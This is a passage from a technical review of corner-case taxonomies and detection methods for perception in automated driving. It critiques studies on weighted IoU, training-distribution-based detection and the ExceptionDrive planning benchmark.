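The 2020 taxonomy covered only cameras and had no category for an ordinary scene that a network gets wrong. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) added radar and lidar and grouped the levels into layers. The sensor layer replaces the pixel level, the content layer contains the domain, object and scene levels, and the temporal layer contains scenarios. A new method layer covers failures that arise inside the model, such as missing a pedestrian on an ordinary street.

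The sensor layer sorts faults by their cause. Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner (2022) reproduce the scheme with examples in *One Ontology to Rule Them All*. A broken lidar mirror is a hardware fault, while the disappearance of a black car from the lidar data is a physical effect. For cameras, dead pixels are hardware faults, and dirt on the lens and overexposure are physical effects. Sorting by cause makes it easier to include other sensors and helps engineers see what needs repair. The old split into local and global outliers, which separated dirt from overexposure, was more useful for choosing a detector.

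In *Space, Time, and Interaction* (2022), Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues created a separate taxonomy for the movements of road users. It sorts unusual movements into 31 categories by their cause and the data needed to recognise them.

A category alone is too coarse for searching a dataset or building a simulation, so Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues called for machine-readable descriptions in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*. Their sketch for an image with glare gives the level as "physical" and the type as "global outlier", which keeps the old split alongside the new one. It also records a low sun, poor visibility, an oncoming vehicle and a pedestrian crossing from left to right. A temporarily hidden pedestrian stays in the description but is marked as not visible. A car could use such records to rely more on radar and lidar during glare, or pass them to its path-planning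 software. These were still proposals in 2021.

In the 2022 paper, Bogdoll and colleagues put part of the idea into practice with an ontology, a machine-readable model of classes and the relations between them. It has 100 classes, including the corner case levels. A user scripts a scenario, and the software converts it into a file that the driving simulator CARLA can run. They created eight scenarios that cover all five levels, including sudden fog, a vending machine falling onto the road and a crowd of runners. They then combined some of these into two more, one of which has both the runners and an erratic cyclist in the opposite lane.

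The levels were evidently broad enough to organise a varied catalogue, but dead pixels needed a separate script that someone had to start by hand. The researchers also did not train or test a perception model on any of the scenarios, so it remains unknown whether a training set that covers every level makes a model safer.

### Which corner cases harm a perception model?

A few wrong pixels on a nearby pedestrian hardly change the IoU of a large image. In 2023 Breitenstein and colleagues proposed a relevance-weighted IoU, in which some errors count more than others:

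IoU_w(s) = Σ TP(i, s) / Σ [TP(i, s) + (FP(i, s) + FN(i, s)) × w(i)]

The sums run over all pixels i, s is the class, and w(i) is the weight of an error at pixel i. If every weight is 1, the result is the ordinary IoU. With 80 correct pixels and 20 wrong ones, the ordinary IoU is 80 / 100 = 0.80. If each error counts double, the weighted IoU is 80 / (80 + 40), or about 0.67.

Five criteria determine the weight. An error counts more if

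- many pedestrians or riders are nearby in the image (crowdedness),
- the network gives its chosen class a low probability (confidence),
- the chosen class rarely appears in that part of the training images (spatial diversity),
- the pixel belongs to something close to the car (time to collision),
- the confusion could cause a severe accident, as when the network labels a person as road (misclassification cost).

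Each criterion gives a value from 0 to 2, and a value of 0.5 on all five produces a weight of 1.

Two of the criteria have clear weaknesses. The time to collision assumes a speed of 50 km/h throughout, so it effectively measures distance. A parked car and an oncoming car get the same value if they are equally far away. It still improves on the 2019 height weighting because it uses measured depth. The confidence criterion reduces the penalty when the network is confident but wrong, although a confident mistake about a pedestrian may be especially dangerous.

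Breitenstein and colleagues tested a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. On the validation images, it had an mIoU of 80.23% and a weighted mIoU of 80.35%. On a hand-picked subset of corner cases, the mIoU was 74.12% and the weighted mIoU was 72.33%.

| Type of corner case | mIoU | Weighted mIoU | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 79.48% | 78.98% | −0.50 |
| Physical | 78.34% | 79.14% | +0.80 |
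| Domain | 54.06% | 48.98% | −5.08 |
| Object | 80.12% | 80.46% | +0.34 |
| Contextual anomaly | 76.21% | 74.92% | −1.29 |
| Collective anomaly | 78.01% | 75.71% | −2.30 |

Breitenstein and colleagues took a lower weighted score as a sign that a corner case type is relevant, and concluded that domain shifts and collective anomalies matter most. The evidence is stronger for domain shifts, where the ordinary mIoU was also far lower. For collective anomalies, it was only about two points below the validation figure. The weighted score dropped further partly because its crowdedness criterion gives more weight to errors in crowds, and collective anomalies are often crowds.

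The difference between the two scores shows whether errors fall in heavily weighted areas, but not how many errors there are. One overexposed image had an mIoU of 41.85% and a weighted mIoU of 43.04%, and the researchers concluded from this that overexposure was irrelevant to their network. But the average validation image scored 61.47%, so the network did worse than average on this one, whether because of the overexposure or something else.

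In another test, they replaced part of a pedestrian in the network's output with "road". The altered output had an mIoU of 60.67%, close to that of the average image, but a weighted mIoU of 56.03%. The weighted mIoU should expose this kind of error, but they did not report either score for the unaltered output, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the two scores came from the change.

The study also used only three images per type. One object-level example lost 3.55 points through the weighting, although the object level as a whole gained slightly, so a different choice of images could easily have changed the ranking. The study simulated motion blur because Cityscapes contains no hardware faults, and it left out the scenario level because the network works on single images.

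### The case for a definition based on training data

In 2025, Schmidt and colleagues made the more basic objection that categories built from examples are subjective, reflect what people find difficult, and ignore what a model has seen in training. Their example is the traffic jam, which a 2021 paper on detection methods from Fingscheidt's group lists as a collective anomaly. Yet BMW and Daimler have Level 3 systems that, according to Schmidt and colleagues, operate only in traffic jams. A Level 3 system drives the car by itself under set conditions, but a person must take over when prompted.

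In symbols, their alternative definition is P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the training distribution, x is the sensor data and y is the correct label. It covers two types of corner case. In a semantic corner case, the label is new and part of the image is unfamiliar, but the image as a whole looks normal, such as a bear on an ordinary street. In a co-variate corner case, the labels are familiar but the whole image looks different, such as the same street under snow.

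The formula needs some interpretation, because a finite training set contains no exact copy of a new photograph, and its distribution, taken literally, gives every new image a probability of zero. Schmidt and colleagues therefore estimate how close an image is to the training set. They run it through the first part of a segmentation network, average each resulting feature over the image, and compare these averages with a statistical model of the training images. The result depends on the network as well as the data, and someone still has to choose a threshold.

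They tested this detector with Cityscapes as the normal data and five other datasets as co-variate corner cases. They measured AUROC, which is the same as the AUC in the accident-video tests, so 50% again means no better than guessing. The detector scored more than 99% on four of the datasets: Indian roads, an Audi dataset, bad weather and night driving, and rainy Cityscapes images. It scored only about 85% on foggy Cityscapes images.

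A high AUROC does not show that a shift is harmful. The researchers had chosen the Audi dataset as an example of a minor shift, but the detector separated it from Cityscapes as cleanly as it separated images of Indian roads. It may have been responding to a different camera. The researchers also measured how well two segmentation networks, P2F and U3HS, performed in fog.

| Fog strength | AUROC of the detector | mIoU of P2F | mIoU of U3HS |
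|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 67.81% | 75.79% | 58.81% |
| 0.01 | 87.21% | 73.64% | 56.18% |
| 0.02 | 98.50% | 68.49% | 51.89% |

Thin fog was hard to detect but impaired perception less than thick fog. This suits a warning system, which should not raise an alarm when perception still works. Schmidt and colleagues reported a strong correlation between detection and impairment, but they based it on only three fog strengths.

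### How much of the criticism applies?

The taxonomy's wording supports a partial reply. In 2021 Breitenstein and colleagues described scene-level corner cases as known classes in "unseen quantities or locations", and novel and anomalous scenarios as patterns that "have not been observed". In their railway crossing example, the perception algorithm has never encountered a crossing. On this reading, a traffic jam is an anomaly only for a model trained without traffic jams. Schmidt and colleagues repeat much of this wording in their comparison of the two approaches.

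The criticism does apply to the list of examples. The entry for the rush-hour jam doesn't mention training data, and the taxonomy gives no method for deciding whether a quantity is unseen. Heidecker's method layer accounts for some failures that depend on the model and its data, but it doesn't make the older examples more precise.

A definition based only on training data also works poorly for sensor faults. Under that definition, glare, like fog, stops being a corner case once the training set contains enough of it, even though the sun can still hide a pedestrian completely.

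Schmidt and colleagues also concede that their method doesn't cover risky scenarios. Such scenarios are familiar from training, and the danger is often something the current image doesn't show, such as a child behind a parked car. Their detector works on single images, and they leave the use of information over time to future work. It may therefore classify the clearest corner case in the 2019 experiments, a pedestrian who suddenly crosses in a bend, as normal.

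Small sensor faults are another gap. In a test with white boxes painted over the image, the detector did not reliably find boxes smaller than about 0.7% of the image area, and the researchers excluded those boxes from the analysis. A few dead pixels would cover much less of the image than that.

Their experiments do support one idea behind the taxonomy, that different corner cases need different detectors. P2F and U3HS find unknown objects by estimating the uncertainty of each pixel. When Schmidt and colleagues averaged this uncertainty over the whole image to detect domain shifts, U3HS had an AUROC of only 9.5% on Indian roads, because its uncertainty was usually lower for the foreign images than for the familiar ones. Schmidt and colleagues' framework therefore uses one method for unknown objects and another for changes to the whole image.

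### Is the order of difficulty correct?

None of these studies properly tests the claim that corner cases become harder to detect from the pixel level up to the scenario level. The 2023 experiment measured how much they harm segmentation rather than how hard they are to detect. A corner case such as thick fog can be easy to detect and still ruin the output.

Schmidt and colleagues did measure detection, and their results vary widely within a single level. Fog belongs to the domain level at every strength, but the AUROC for detecting it ranged from 68% to 98.5%. They also added fog to Lost & Found, a dataset of street images with small obstacles, so they could look for an object-level and a domain-level corner case in the same pictures. In the thinnest fog, P2F could find 95% of the obstacle pixels while wrongly flagging 16% of the others. The fog detector's AUROC was 60.5%, not much better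 than guessing.

Here the object seems to have been easier to detect than the domain shift, contrary to the taxonomy's order. The comparison is loose because one figure is for pixels and the other is for whole images. A proper test would need labelled examples from every level, a way to match their severity, and a common measure. Without such a test, the order remains a plausible guide to how much context a detector needs, but it doesn't reliably predict how well the detector will perform.

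### From perception to planning

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite the levels as background in *ExceptionDrive* but do not use them to organise their benchmark. They test planners, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path. They consider a taxonomy based on objects or appearance insufficient for this purpose because the same vehicle can require different responses. The car may have to stop if another vehicle blocks its lane, give way if that vehicle is in a junction, or drive around it if there is room. Two hazards that look nothing alike may also both require the car to avoid the same patch of road.

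This is a fair description of the object and scene levels. The scenario level does account for collision risk, but its three types are too broad to specify what the car should do. Bolte and colleagues' 2019 definition required a relevant location, a condition that the later taxonomy largely lost. *ExceptionDrive* restores it by marking a region that the car must not enter.

The benchmark has 21 tasks in six families, including sudden emergence, lane blockage and road-surface hazards. Luo and colleagues used an image editor to insert hazards into real street scenes, which produced 3,181 approved pairs of original and edited scenes. They then checked whether the paths from seven planners entered the marked region. The best planner's paths did so in 78.1% of the edited scenes, and the worst planner's in 92.1%. The test evaluates planned paths, not complete drives, so it doesn't show how often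 a car would crash.

Luo and colleagues also tried something close to the 2021 proposal to pass corner case descriptions on to later parts of the driving system. One vision-language model wrote a short record describing any hazard in the scene, its type and a recommended response. A second model then chose a strategy, such as stopping or giving way. With the record, the second model's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 70.7%, and the share of hazardous scenes in which its choice was not cautious enough fell from 45.5% to 29.2%. Because the record included a recommended response, the improvement may be due more to that recommendation than to the hazard categories.
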